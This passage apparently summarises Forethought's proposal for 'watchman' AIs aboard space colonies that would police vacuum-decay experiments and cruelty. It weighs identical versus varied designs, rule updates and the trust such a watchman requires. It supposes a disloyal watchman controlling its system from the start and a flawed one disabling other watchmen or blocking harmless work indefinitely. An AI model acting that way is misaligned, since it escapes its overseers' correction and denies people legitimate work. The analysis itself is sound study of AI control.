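- **The destruction of everyone.** It may be possible to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in space itself that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path.
- **Suffering on an enormous scale.** A cruel colony could cause far more of it than anyone ever has on Earth.

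Otherwise, colonists would govern themselves. The watchman would need enough power to defeat anyone in its system. It would monitor heavy industry, computing and the creation of new superintelligences, and it would require every departing probe to carry a copy of the watchman. It might also collect taxes for shared projects and enforce contracts between systems.

Forethought argues that enforcement has to be local because punishment from another galaxy would come millions of years late. Neighbours might also leave the punishment to someone else. Suppose Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each agree to use some of their resources for the other's benefit. If Andy cheats from the start, Earl will keep using his resources for Andy's benefit for more than two million years before he finds out. Nobody could punish a colony for causing vacuum decay. A strong defence that protects peaceful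 colonies from conquest also prevents outsiders from rescuing the inhabitants of a colony that tortures them.

The choice between identical and varied deputies applies to the watchmen too. A single bug in identical watchmen could put every settled system at risk, but using many designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. The better choice depends on the danger, although Forethought treats this as an unavoidable trade-off. Suppose there are 1,000 systems and each design has a 0.1% chance of a fatal flaw. The chance that at least one watchman is flawed is 0.1% with a single design and 63% with 1,000 independent designs. A single design is therefore much safer for preventing vacuum decay, since one failure is enough to cause it. Variety is better for crimes that stay within one system because it prevents all the watchmen from failing together.

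If each system had three different watchmen and any one of them could block a dangerous experiment, all three would have to fail before it went ahead. But each watchman is supposed to be stronger than everything else in its system, and three can't all be stronger than one another. A flawed one might disable the other two, or block harmless work indefinitely.

### Who watches the watchman?

The rules themselves could be wrong. Forethought warns that rules that are too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral and social progress. Colonists could also find loopholes in rules that are too narrow, or rewrite rules that are too easy to change. Forethought suggests delaying the first launches until people have thought carefully about the rules, and letting legitimate authorities send updates later. Signing the updates would not help if the wrong people took control of the signing authority.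 An urgent update, such as a warning about a newly discovered way to destroy the universe, might also arrive too late.

The watchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Vacuum decay in one galaxy could then no longer reach the rest. People within each galaxy would be free of surveillance but would lose their protection against extreme cruelty.

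The proposal depends on a watchman that enforces these rules and nothing more. Forethought wants the watchman to be completely reliable, admits that nobody can achieve this today, and hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software will eventually make it possible. If such strong guarantees prove impossible, Forethought would probably oppose the plan.

The principal would no longer have to trust the colonists, but it would need far more trust in the watchman than it would have needed in any one colonist. A disloyal watchman would control the system from the start, without having to try to take it over as a disloyal colonist would. However, the watchman has a narrower job than an agent that builds and runs a colony, and people could spend centuries examining one design before launching it.

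A narrow job can still be complex, though. A short proven program can guard a valve, but the watchman would need broad judgement to recognise that an unfamiliar physics experiment threatens the universe or that a new kind of computer program is suffering. It would also have to keep improving to stay ahead of everyone in its system, so any guarantee would have to cover versions of it that didn't exist at launch.

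The same condition applies to the Ruler. If it could build a watchman this reliable, it could safely send at least that kind of deputy to another star, and distrust would no longer be a reason to stay at home. Otherwise, adding a watchman to every probe would give it another powerful agent to fear in each system.
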